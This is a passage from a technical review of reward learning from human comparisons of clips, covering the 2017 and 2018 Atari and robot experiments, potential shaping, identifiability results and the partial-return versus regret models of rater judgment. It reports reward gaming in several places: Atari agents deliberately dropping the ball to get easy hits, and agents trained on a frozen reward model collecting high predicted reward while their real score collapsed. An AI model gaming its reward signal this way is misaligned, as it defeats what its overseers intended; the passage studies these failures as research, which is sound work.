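The Atari games still restarted as usual, but Christiano and colleagues hid the signals for a lost life and for the end of an episode. To the agent, training was one continuous episode in which the screen sometimes jumped back to the opening position. The software for the robot tasks normally ends an episode when the robot falls over. The researchers replaced this rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons.

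They hid the end of each episode from the agent because it gives away information about the task. An agent that collects positive rewards gets no more once the episode ends, so when falling ends the episode, the agent can learn to stay upright even if no rater ever objects to falling. With the signal hidden, the agent can learn about the goal only from the raters or from the environment itself.

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same arrangement and showed that hiding the restarts had side effects. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air before its supply runs out, but the agent never learned to surface. The end of each game carried a small penalty, but the agent could gain more reward than it lost by staying underwater and shooting for longer, and the game then restarted. The comparisons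 also failed to convey how many more points the game awards for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The agent scored about 500 points, against 12,400 for one trained on the game's own score.

Breakout and Pong had a different problem. The human rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and after a miss the game serves a new ball that is easy to hit. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports in an appendix that dropping the ball on purpose was therefore sometimes worthwhile. Although the agent could not choose its starting state, it could trigger a restart that put it in a favorable state.

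### Using demonstrations to reach new situations

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to solve a problem caused by the lack of resets. Clips can come only from places the agent has been, so an agent that explores badly produces clips that look much the same, and the rater can teach it little. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

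They therefore began with recordings of an expert playing the game. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, and its play then supplied the first clips for comparison. The rest of the procedure was close to the 2017 one. It used 25-step clips, summed rewards and the 10% allowance, and it discarded pairs that the rater couldn't compare. But they used a single reward model instead of an ensemble and picked clips at random. A full run lasted 50 million steps and used 6,800 labels, most of them synthetic.

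With about 1,000 comparisons, the method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and in Pong and Enduro it played better than humans. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and helped most in games that are hard to explore.

In some runs, the program also generated comparisons without human input. It paired each of the agent's initial clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labeled the demonstration clip as better, regardless of what happened in either one. The two clips could come from entirely different parts of the game. These comparisons helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor.

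Ibarz and colleagues also plotted the learned reward against the true reward, which shows how well answers about different situations combine into a single scale. With synthetic labels the two mostly agreed, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. The size of the difference between two clips was harder to learn than which clip earned more. Comparing a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip gives the same answer as comparing it with a 100-point clip. As *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* explains, the model can distinguish these cases only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link the amounts, as in the chess analogy.

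With human labels, the learned reward did not match the true reward in Breakout, Pong or Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalized every death, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Raters also made random mistakes on 5% to 10% of the pairs, which did little harm in most games but more harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

The Qbert results may help explain the 2017 failure. Over 25 steps, the reward learned from synthetic answers distinguished between covering one tile and covering two, but the reward learned from human answers did not. Over 1,000 steps, both agreed well with the true score. This is consistent with the suspicion that people find short clips of the game hard to judge, although the later agent also had demonstrations and a different learning algorithm. The algorithm alone could make a large difference. Without demonstrations, Ibarz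 and colleagues reached 1,600 points in Enduro, where the 2017 algorithm had scored zero, but only 3,000 in BeamRider, where the 2017 algorithm had scored 10,000.

Ibarz and colleagues also confirmed that queries have to continue during training. When they trained a new agent on a finished reward model, without further answers from raters, the agent in three games learned to collect large predicted rewards while its real score collapsed. During normal training, raters could mark down such behaviour as soon as it appeared in the clips.

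### Later methods that keep the design

The 2017 approach is still in use. For robot learning, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes the standard query as two states or segments from two different trajectories. Much of the change since 2017 has been in who answers the queries. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, traces the work from Christiano and colleagues to PEBBLE, which needs fewer human labels because it rescores stored experience whenever the reward model changes, and to B-Pref, which replaces people with simulated raters designed to make errors.

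*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) builds on PEBBLE. It keeps the pairs of recorded clips, the summed rewards and the ensemble of three, but starts from a rough reward available in advance, such as the negative distance between a robot's hand and an object. The comparisons train only a correction that is added to this rough reward. This makes it easier to learn from clips that start in different states, because the rough reward scores every situation on a common scale before anyone answers a query. The method can work even when the rough reward is wrong. In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed its sign, and the robot still learned to press a button every time because the trained correction undid the reversal.

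They also ran a test with five volunteers, who answered 400 queries about a simulated robot opening a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, this test is weaker evidence of how people judge unlike situations than the one in 2017. The volunteers had to avoid ties, and the screen showed each clip's cumulative reward as a reference, so they could compare two numbers when the scenes were hard to compare.

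*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses people's answers about one set of tasks to learn another, so the comparisons have to carry over between tasks and robots as well as between starting states. Annotators compare 100 pairs of clips for each of up to three source tasks. For a new task, a program matches new pairs to old ones by how the two clips in each pair differ, then copies the old answers, giving them less weight where the match is uncertain. The reward model again fits these answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. The method still did well when the source tasks involved a different robot, though performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points.

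*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) also compares clips that start from different states, but without a reward model. The paper notes that some environments cannot provide two clips from the same state. The method shows each pair of clips to a rater many times and uses the share of votes to estimate the difference between their scores. A clip's score includes an estimate of the reward the agent would earn after the clip ends. The method then makes the actions in the first clip more likely if that clip scored higher and less likely if it scored lower, in proportion to the difference.

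In this design, a favourable starting state raises a clip's score whatever the agent does next. It therefore raises the scores of good and bad actions from that state equally, and the effect cancels out over many clips. Different starting states add noise to the training signal, but they don't favour any particular action. Averaging out the noise takes a lot of feedback. In the robot experiments, a simulated rater gave 50 answers for every pair, and Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where answers are easy to obtain.

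## What can each kind of comparison reveal about the reward?

A reward model can fit every answer a person has given and still differ from the reward behind those answers. To rule out a shortage of data as the cause, suppose that a person answers every possible query any number of times, always following the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of rewards in each clip. (Whether people judge by that sum is a separate question.) Two reward functions that predict the same probabilities for every query cannot be distinguished using this data, however much of it we collect. Which reward functions we cannot rule out depends on where the clips start, where they stop and how long they last.

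### How potential shaping changes a clip's score

Much of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved to leave optimal policies unchanged. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the shaped reward for a step from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take a clip of n steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_n and add up its shaped rewards, multiplying the reward t steps in by γ^t. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the clip's original return, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every state in the middle of the clip, which leaves

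G′ = G + γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀),

where G is the return under the original reward and G′ the return under the shaped one. Shaping therefore changes a clip's score by the discounted potential of its last state minus the potential of its first, whatever happens in between.

Φ(s₀) drops out of the difference between two clips' scores if they start in the same state, but generally remains if they don't. The last-state term disappears when the trajectories are complete. For a run that ends, the definition of shaping sets the potential of the final state to zero. For a run that goes on forever, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that γⁿΦ(s_n) shrinks to zero as n grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping therefore changes the return of a complete trajectory only by −Φ(s₀), so it has no effect on a comparison of two complete trajectories from the same state.

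*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the converse. Suppose that switching from R to R′ changes the return of every complete trajectory by an amount that depends only on its starting state, and call that amount −Φ(s). The reward for a step from s to s′ equals the return from s minus γ times the return from s′. Under R′ this is

[G(from s) − Φ(s)] − γ[G(from s′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

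which is potential shaping. Unlimited same-start comparisons of complete trajectories therefore determine the reward up to potential shaping, and leave nothing else open in the states they cover.

In the corridor, let the potential of square x be x − 10, which is zero at the exit. A step right raises the potential by 1, so its reward goes from −1 to 0. A step left lowers the potential by 1, so its reward goes from −1 to −2. Pushing against the wall at square 0 leaves the potential unchanged, so its reward stays at −1. This potential is the optimal value V*(x), so the shaped reward measures how much each step loses compared with the best move.

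| Clips compared | Original scores | Shaped scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8-9-10 and 8-7-8-9-10 | −2 and −4 | 0 and −2 |
| 8-7-8-9-10 and a direct run from 2 to 10 | −4 and −8 | −2 and 0 |
| 5-6-7 and 5-6-5 | −2 and −2 | 0 and −2 |

In the first pair, both runs start on square 8 and reach the exit. The direct run scores 2 points higher than the other under either reward, so both rewards predict that a person picks it with probability 0.88.

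The two trajectories in the second pair start in different places. The original reward favours the detour by 4 because the detour starts much nearer the exit, and a person who judges by this reward picks the detour with probability 0.98. The shaped reward favours the direct run by 2, so the probability of picking the detour falls to 0.12. A few answers to this query would be enough to rule out one of the rewards.

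The clips in the third pair start in the same place but stop before the exit. They tie under the original reward, but under the shaped reward the clip that got closer to the exit scores higher. A shared start therefore does not guarantee that shaping leaves the comparison unchanged unless both trajectories are complete.

Very short same-start clips have a worse problem. If every clip lasts one step and both clips in a pair start in the same state, a person compares only the immediate rewards of the actions available there. Adding 5 to the reward for every step from square 3 would change none of the predicted preferences, but it would teach the agent to keep returning to square 3 instead of leaving. Preference training of language models similarly leaves an offset for each prompt undetermined. Two-step clips from square 2 would reveal the bonus, because only some of them pass through square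 3.

### Unlimited comparisons of fragments and of complete trajectories

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data the same. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a discount factor between 0 and 1, and a reward that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Their fragments are stretches of behaviour of any finite length that may start in any state. Their complete trajectories start in one of the task's starting states. They use the Bradley-Terry model for noisy answers and multiply both scores by a known number β, which sets how reliably the person picks the better item.

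| Items compared | Answers | What unlimited answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Bradley-Terry noise | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Complete trajectories | Bradley-Terry noise | Shaping with equal potential in all usual starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Fragments | No mistakes | At least the scale of the reward, in some environments much more; rewards for impossible transitions |
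| Complete trajectories | No mistakes | At least the same shaping, the scale, and rewards for unreachable transitions |

An impossible transition is one the environment never produces, such as a jump from square 2 to square 9. An unreachable transition may be possible, but no run from the usual starting states gets to it.

The proof of the first result uses an empty fragment, which contains no steps and has a return of 0. Comparing it with a single step gives the reward for that step directly:

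R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that the person prefers the step to nothing. In the corridor, with β = 1, a person would prefer a step to no step about 27% of the time, and ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1.

Experimenters cannot show a person an empty clip, however, and in most experiments the two clips have the same length. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. If all clips last one step but may start anywhere, unlimited comparisons determine every reward up to one shared constant. Longer clips can leave more undetermined. For example, adding 1 to every step from an even square of the corridor and subtracting 1 from every step from an odd square leaves the total of a two-step clip unchanged unless the agent pushes against the wall at square 0, so only clips with such a push could reveal the difference.

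The first result also depends on resets, because some of its fragments start in states that no ordinary run reaches, and only an arbitrary reset could produce those fragments. Without such resets, clips can determine rewards only for transitions that the agent reaches. In practice the limit is tighter, because comparisons identify differences in reward only where the collected pairs cover them, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states for preference data in general.

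For complete trajectories, the condition on the potential restricts it only if there is more than one usual starting state. If every run starts in the same state, every potential meets the condition, and the comparisons cannot reveal shaping with any of them. If runs through the corridor start on either square 8 or square 2, and the person compares runs from one square with runs from the other, the potential x − 10 fails the condition because it equals −2 on square 8 and −8 on square 2.

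Two complete runs from the same starting state may follow the same path to a later state and separate only there, in which case the difference between their returns comes entirely from what follows. With unlimited data, an episodic reset to one state therefore gives the same information as same-start comparisons from every state the agent can reach, and arbitrary resets add only comparisons from states it cannot reach. With limited data, arbitrary resets also help with reachable states, because discounting multiplies a difference that begins t steps into a run by γ^t, which makes late differences hard to detect.

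### Why mistakes carry information

According to the table, a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does, because how often they make mistakes shows how far apart two scores are. A perfect judge shows only which score is higher.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this affects behaviour. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. Gambling is better if the prize is above 10. A perfect judge of outcomes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from these answers whether the agent should gamble.

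Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a person would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 8,100 answers if the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11. Unlimited answers would distinguish the two prizes, but real datasets are far too small, and ordinary lapses of attention would far outnumber such rare errors. Outcomes of intermediate value would help, as they did in the Atari experiments, by splitting a large difference in value into smaller ones.

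The same problem can arise in an environment without randomness. Knox and colleagues construct tasks in which an agent can either finish in one step with a large penalty or take a longer route whose steps each have a smaller penalty. Suppose the one-step route has a reward of −10 and the longer route has two steps with equal rewards. A perfect judge who compares only single steps gives the same answers whether each of those two steps has a reward of −4 or −6. But the longer route is better than the one-step route in the first case, where it totals −8, and worse in the second, where it totals −12.

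Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy answers rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. An alternative that doesn't depend on mistakes is to ask people to compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over complete trajectories. If a person always picks the lottery with the higher expected return, their choices determine the reward except for its scale, the same shaping as before, and the rewards for unreachable transitions. In the gambling example, this would mean asking about the gamble itself instead of its possible outcomes.

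All of these results also assume that the person's answers depend on a single reward number per step and that the person can always choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "can't tell" answers, which Christiano and colleagues discarded, as evidence. If one car drives faster and the other more safely, the learner can infer from a person's refusal to choose that two objectives conflict. Their model therefore learns a reward with several components, which is harder to fit. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model with the properties they require has a convex loss, so training can get stuck on a solution that is not the best one.

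### When the environment changes

An agent that stays in the same environment doesn't need the information that shaping hides. Shaping lowers the expected return from state s by Φ(s) under every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The agent learns to walk right under either corridor reward. It also can't exploit the shaping terms by walking in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop may carry positive shaping rewards, but their discounted total over a whole run is the same for every policy.

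Skalse and colleagues conclude that in a fixed environment, noisy comparisons of either fragments or complete trajectories determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy. Perfect comparisons of fragments do not always, as the gambling example shows.

Potential shaping also preserves the optimal policies under new dynamics, provided that the reward for a step still depends on the next state actually reached. Many reward models, including the 2017 one, do not meet this condition because they do not take the next state as an input. In a deterministic environment, such a model can still represent a shaped reward, because the state and action determine the next state.

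In the corridor, the model could learn a reward of 0 for pressing "right" and −2 for pressing "left". Suppose somebody then swaps the controls, so that pressing "right" moves the agent left. The original reward of −1 per step still sends the agent to the exit. Under the learned reward, however, the agent can press "right" forever without penalty but loses 2 each time it presses "left" to move towards the exit, so it walks to square 0 and stays there. Same-start comparisons of complete runs could not have ruled out this reward before the change, but comparisons between runs from squares 8 and 2 could have, and so could comparisons of clips that stop short of the exit.

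No comparison in the old environment can reveal the reward for transitions that were impossible there. If the new corridor has a door from square 2 to square 9, the learned reward for going through it is whatever the neural network happens to output. Comparing two clips with different starting points doesn't help, since neither clip can contain the door.

Demonstrations can reveal even less about the reward. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods use only what an expert's actions reveal about their expected value, so they can't distinguish rewards that differ across an action's random outcomes but have the same average. Suppose a box contains gold or stone with equal probability. Opening it has the same expected reward whether gold gives 2 and stone gives 0, or gold gives 0 and stone gives 2. In a new environment where the box always contains gold, opening it gives 2 under the first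 reward and 0 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits such data perfectly can have any expected value. Trajectory comparisons don't have this weakness, because the person sees which outcome occurred.

Data from more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study experts who act with a controlled amount of randomness. They show that demonstrations from these experts in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can recover the reward up to a constant. In the corridor, seeing an expert walk to the exit both before and after the swap would rule out the reward tied to the buttons.

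### The same constant at every step

Comparing two clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, even if the clips start in different states, because the constant cancels out. If a task never ends, or always lasts the same number of steps, the constant does not affect how policies rank because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c is a form of potential shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

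But if the agent can affect when a run ends, the constant can change the goal. Adding 2 to every step in the corridor turns the reward of −1 into +1. From square 7, the agent then earns 3 by walking straight out, but it can earn more by walking back and forth, so it learns to avoid the exit. Knox and colleagues describe the same reversal in a grid world. In their tests on tasks of this kind, learning from summed rewards performed very badly without a correction, with both human and synthetic answers.

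*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small tasks for testing reward learning algorithms, includes two that isolate the problem. In both, the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should keep going in the first and end the episode early in the second. In both tasks, equal-length clips from before the end would always tie.

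Complete runs of different lengths do reveal the constant. The direct run from square 8 scores −2 and the detour −4, but after adding 2 to every step they score 2 and 4, which reverses the preference. Clips of equal length can also reveal it if the recording continues after the exit with steps whose reward is fixed at 0. A four-step clip that reaches the exit from square 8 and then waits for two steps scores −2, while one that walks 8-7-8-7-8 scores −4. Adding 2 to each step before the exit again changes the scores to 2 and 4. Knox and colleagues propose extending clips this way, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes it as converting a task that can end at different times into one that continues forever.

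Another option is to fix the length of every run. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, which in effect chooses the constant arbitrarily. They made this choice much safer by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent.

Early endings also make reward learning algorithms hard to evaluate. The documentation for the imitation software library, which includes the 2017 method, warns that two standard tasks become too easy when runs can end early. In Mountain Car, the run ends when the car reaches the top, and in Cart-Pole it ends when the pole falls. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward per step is positive or negative, so one that happens to favour the right sign can do well while learning little from people. For this reason, the library by default stops with an error if someone tries to train the 2017 method on runs of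 varying length.

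## What do people judge when two clips start from different situations?

When a person chooses between two clips, their answer may reflect what happened in each clip, how good a state the agent ended in, or how well the agent acted given where it began. These criteria can favour different clips when the starting states differ, so the learner has to assume which criterion the person used.

### Three ways to score a clip

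Let G be the sum of the rewards inside a clip, s₀ its first state and s_n its last. There are three main candidates for what a person compares:

- Partial return: G
- Return plus end value: G + V*(s_n)
- Regret: V*(s₀) − [G + V*(s_n)], where lower is better

All three can use the Bradley-Terry formula and differ only in the score they put into it. Knox and colleagues proposed modeling human choice with regret, the value the agent lost compared with acting optimally from the clip's first state. If nothing in the environment is random, an optimal clip has zero regret, however bad its starting position, and every other clip has positive regret.

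The corridor shows how much the three can differ. Each clip below lasts three steps, and the value of square x is still −(10 − x).

| Clip | Partial return | Return plus end value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9-8-7-6 | −3 | −7 | 6 |
| B: 2-3-4-5 | −3 | −8 | 0 |
| C: 5-4-3-2 | −3 | −11 | 6 |
| D: 5-6-7-8 | −3 | −5 | 0 |

In clip A the agent starts next to the exit and walks away from it, while in clip B it starts far away and walks towards it. A person who judges by partial return has no preference. Someone who also counts the end value prefers A by 1 point, because A ends on square 6, which is closer to the exit than square 5, where B ends. That person picks A with probability 0.73. Someone who judges by regret prefers B by 6 points and picks A with probability about 0.002.

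Clips C and D both start on square 5. Partial return gives a tie again, but regret and return plus end value now both predict that a person picks D with probability 0.998. These two always agree when the clips start in the same place, because V*(s₀) is then the same for both clips and cancels out. The question of whether people take the starting position into account therefore arises only when the starts differ.

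If the last states also have equal value, all three scores lead to the same choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that this holds for full trajectories that begin and end in the same state, if transitions are deterministic. For example, it holds for two complete runs through the corridor from square 7. Researchers need to know which score people use if they are comparing short clips from anywhere, but not if they are comparing only such runs.

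Knox and colleagues give a less abstract example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, while the scrape lowers the second clip's reward. They suspect that most readers would prefer the second clip. Regret predicts this preference, but so would return plus end value, since only the second car ends up safe. The example is therefore evidence against partial return, but it doesn't show that people take the starting position into account.

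### Good decisions and good luck

When outcomes are random, an agent can act well and still be unlucky, and the formula above would count the bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues avoid this by scoring each action by its average result. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps.

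If the prize in the earlier example is 11, gambling is worth 0.5 on average, counting the possible loss of 10, while playing safe is worth 0. Gambling has a regret of 0 whether the agent wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. Under this model, there is a 0.62 probability that a person picks a clip in which the agent gambles and loses 10 over a clip in which it plays safe.

That is hard for a person who has just watched the agent lose. Knox and colleagues list it among the assumptions of their model and suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome. For people who judge the outcome, they suggest keeping the simpler formula, which includes the effect of luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a version of this idea the change-in-expected-return model. Under the simpler formula, the losing gamble has a regret of 10.5, so a person would almost always prefer the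 safe clip.

### The delivery experiment

To test which model better describes people's choices, Knox and colleagues collected comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The clips showed a delivery agent moving through a grid of roads, one cell at a time. The agent gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for running into a sheep, and either event ended the run. For each step that didn't end the run, it lost 1 point on a white road and 2 on brick. Some cells also held a coin, which added 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracted 1. Coins stayed in place after the agent passed over them, but a coin could at best cancel the penalty for the road, so the agent couldn't gain points by circling over it.

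In this task, the partial return and regret models can predict different preferences. Three steps along an empty white road have a partial return of −3 whether they bring the agent closer to its destination or take it further away, but their regret differs. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Rewards learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies, from both human and synthetic answers.

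All moves in the delivery task were deterministic, so the experiment can't show whether people overlook bad luck when they compare clips with different starts. Regret's advantage over partial return also doesn't show by itself that people subtract the full value of the starting state, since they might subtract only part of it. Suppose a person scores clips by G + V*(s_n) − kV*(s₀), where k = 0 corresponds to return plus end value and k = 1 to regret. Clip A then scores −7 + k and clip B scores −8 + 8k, so the person prefers B whenever k is above 1/7.

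Queries of this kind could measure how much allowance people make for a bad start. The experimenter would need clips whose starting and ending values vary independently, and could get them by resetting a simulator to chosen states or by searching a large collection of recordings.

### What answers based on regret would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which model we would want people to follow. They proved that unlimited answers based on regret, covering every possible clip of a given length, determine which policies are optimal. Regret is never negative and only optimal clips have zero regret, so the clips a person ranks highest are exactly the optimal ones. Together, these clips show every optimal action in every state. The proof holds even if the person never makes a mistake, whereas identifying the optimal policies from partial return sometimes requires the information in people's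 mistakes.

In the corridor, every one-step clip has a partial return of −1, so comparing clips by partial return gives no information about which way to walk. Regret is 0 for a step to the right and 2 for a step to the left, so comparing even one pair of these steps from the same square by regret does give that information.

Judgments based on regret can also reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, which comparisons of equal-length clips by partial return can't detect. Suppose the reward in the corridor were +1 per step instead of −1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying inside forever would give a return of 10, while stepping through the exit would give a return of 1, for a regret of 9. A person judging by regret would mark down clips that reach the exit under this reward, but not under the original one. Knox and colleagues note that the discount factor also affects answers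 based on regret, while one-step clips judged by partial return contain no information about it.

But regret hides something that partial return reveals. Potential shaping with a potential Φ lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s). Without discounting, it changes the three scores as follows:

| Score | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀) |
| Return plus end value | −Φ(s₀) |
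| Regret | None |

If people judge by regret, no comparison can distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, wherever the clips start. The earlier finding that comparing clips with different starting states can reveal shaping therefore holds only if people don't fully adjust for the starting state.

A learner that assumes the wrong score can even reject the true reward. In the earlier pair of complete runs, one takes a detour from square 8 and the other goes directly from square 2. A person who judges by regret picks the direct run with probability 0.88, since it contains no wasted steps. But under the true reward of −1 per step, a learner that assumes partial return predicts that the person will pick the detour with probability 0.98. After a few answers favouring the direct run, the learner would reject the true reward in favour of the shaped one.

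### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The shaped reward in this example is the optimal advantage function,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. Standard training looks for a number per step whose sum over a clip predicts people's choices. If people judge by regret, A* is such a number, so the network learns an advantage function while the researchers believe it has learned a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the consequences of this misreading.

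If the network learns A* exactly, the mistake does little harm in the original environment. An agent trained with A* as its reward can avoid every penalty only by acting optimally, so it walks straight to the exit. But the comparisons do not determine whether a constant is added to every step's reward, and if the network adds more than 1, the agent again learns to stay inside the corridor.

An agent that treats the numbers as advantages doesn't have this problem, because it picks the action with the highest number in each state, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which is highest. It also doesn't need reinforcement learning to choose its actions. However, it would still fail if the corridor's controls were swapped, as it did with the shaped reward.

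The mistake can be worse if people judge by return plus end value. With one-step clips, the network would then learn r + V*(s′), which equals Q*(s, a) when nothing is random, again up to a constant. These values are higher near the exit, whichever way the agent is moving, so using them as rewards means rewarding the agent just for being in a promising position. Moving from square 9 back to 8 and then forward to 9 again has a total of −3 − 2 = −5. If the constant adds more than 2.5 to each step, this total becomes positive, and the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop instead of exiting.

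### Why partial return remains the usual choice

Partial return is simple to compute because it is the sum of the reward model's outputs. Computing regret also requires V*, which depends on the reward being learned, so the optimal policy and its values may change whenever the reward model does. Knox and colleagues therefore used an approximation of regret in their learning experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the true reward but did not compute regret for their simulated raters, because finding exact values in tasks with continuous states and actions required too much computation.

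The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when the rater has little expertise, yet comparisons were appealing partly because they don't require an expert. Someone who has never controlled a six-jointed robot can see whether it fell over, but may not know what it could have achieved from an awkward pose.

The other argument for partial return is that Christiano and colleagues used it to teach agents most of their tasks. That success shows the training procedure works, but it isn't good evidence that people judge clips by adding up rewards. If the raters had judged by regret, the same procedure would have produced something like an advantage function, and agents tested in the same environment could still have done well.

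Partial return is also implausible in tasks where the reward stays constant until the end. Knox and colleagues mention chess, Go and football, as well as any task where the agent must reach a goal quickly. Two clips from the middle of a chess game always have the same partial return, even if one shows a brilliant combination and the other shows a player giving away the queen.

### When raters disagree with the true reward

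Later studies provide further evidence that people don't simply add up rewards. In one kind of comparison in Cao and colleagues' window-opening test, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower cumulative reward, even though the screen showed the totals. They explain that behaviour can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect.

Starting positions may also have played a part. The simulator's reward for this task is high at every step when the window is nearly open and the robot's hand is close to the handle. A clip that begins in this position can receive a high total reward even if the robot makes no further progress, while a clip that shows the robot opening the window receives less reward at first. Preferring the second clip would be consistent with judging clips by regret. It would also be consistent with a taste for smooth movement, which the reward doesn't measure.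 The example can't distinguish between these explanations, since Cao and colleagues give no overall rate of such choices.

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) found similar disagreements in a public set of human comparisons of Hopper, the one-legged robot. The raters were domain experts who were told to look for speed and stability, criteria that closely matched the simulator's reward. Even so, they preferred a number of clips with a low true reward.

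Rajaram and colleagues treat such choices as probable errors. Their method, SARA, separates the clips that won their comparison from those that lost, and ignores which clips were paired. A neural network learns what the winning clips have in common, and the agent is rewarded for behaving similarly. Clips that won despite a low true reward tend to lie far from this common pattern, so they have little influence.

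Filtering out answers that favor the lower-reward clip makes the method less sensitive to careless answers, but some of these answers may not be mistakes. A Hopper that starts off balance and recovers may earn little reward during the clip and still have acted better than one that starts in full stride and stumbles. If the raters took the starting situations into account, filtering out these answers loses information about how to recover.

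One result from Rajaram and colleagues also bears on what networks learn from human answers. As a baseline, they tested a Preference Transformer, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula that takes earlier steps into account when it scores a step. On one Hopper dataset, its rewards barely correlated with the simulator's (−0.09), yet policies trained on them scored about 90, compared with 81 for policies trained on the true reward. This could happen if the network had learned something closer to an advantage, which needn't resemble the reward step by step. However, the scores varied a lot between runs, and Rajaram and colleagues explain the result differently. They suggest that good labels on data rich in expert behaviour can provide a better training signal than the environment's own reward.

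If people don't judge clips by partial return, simulated raters that use partial return are a poor substitute for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole trajectories instead of clips. Their method repairs a faulty hand-written reward by comparing trajectories from a policy trained on it with those from a reference policy. The trajectories share their first and last states, so summed rewards give the same labels as the change-in-expected-return model.

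This makes it harder for the learner to infer which steps led to an answer, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it added noise to their results. It would also be impractical with human raters on some of their tasks, such as a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes in which one trajectory lasts 5,760 steps.

### Telling raters what to judge

Researchers could try to teach people to judge in a particular way instead of finding out how they already judge. Knox and colleagues suspect that both training and interface design can influence whether people judge by decisions or outcomes. Christiano and colleagues' Atari instructions encouraged raters to judge by partial return, but no comparison group went without them, so their effect is unknown. The window-opening test by Cao and colleagues suggests that an on-screen hint is not enough, even with a practice round.

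The best instruction depends on what the learned function is for. Asking raters which agent made better decisions from where it started would encourage answers based on regret. In principle, these answers are enough to find optimal behaviour in the current environment, even if raters make no mistakes. Asking raters to count only the events in the clip would encourage answers based on partial return, which can be used to learn a reward that still works after the environment changes. This instruction may be harder to follow, because raters must ignore a crash they can see coming.

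### Learning advantages on purpose

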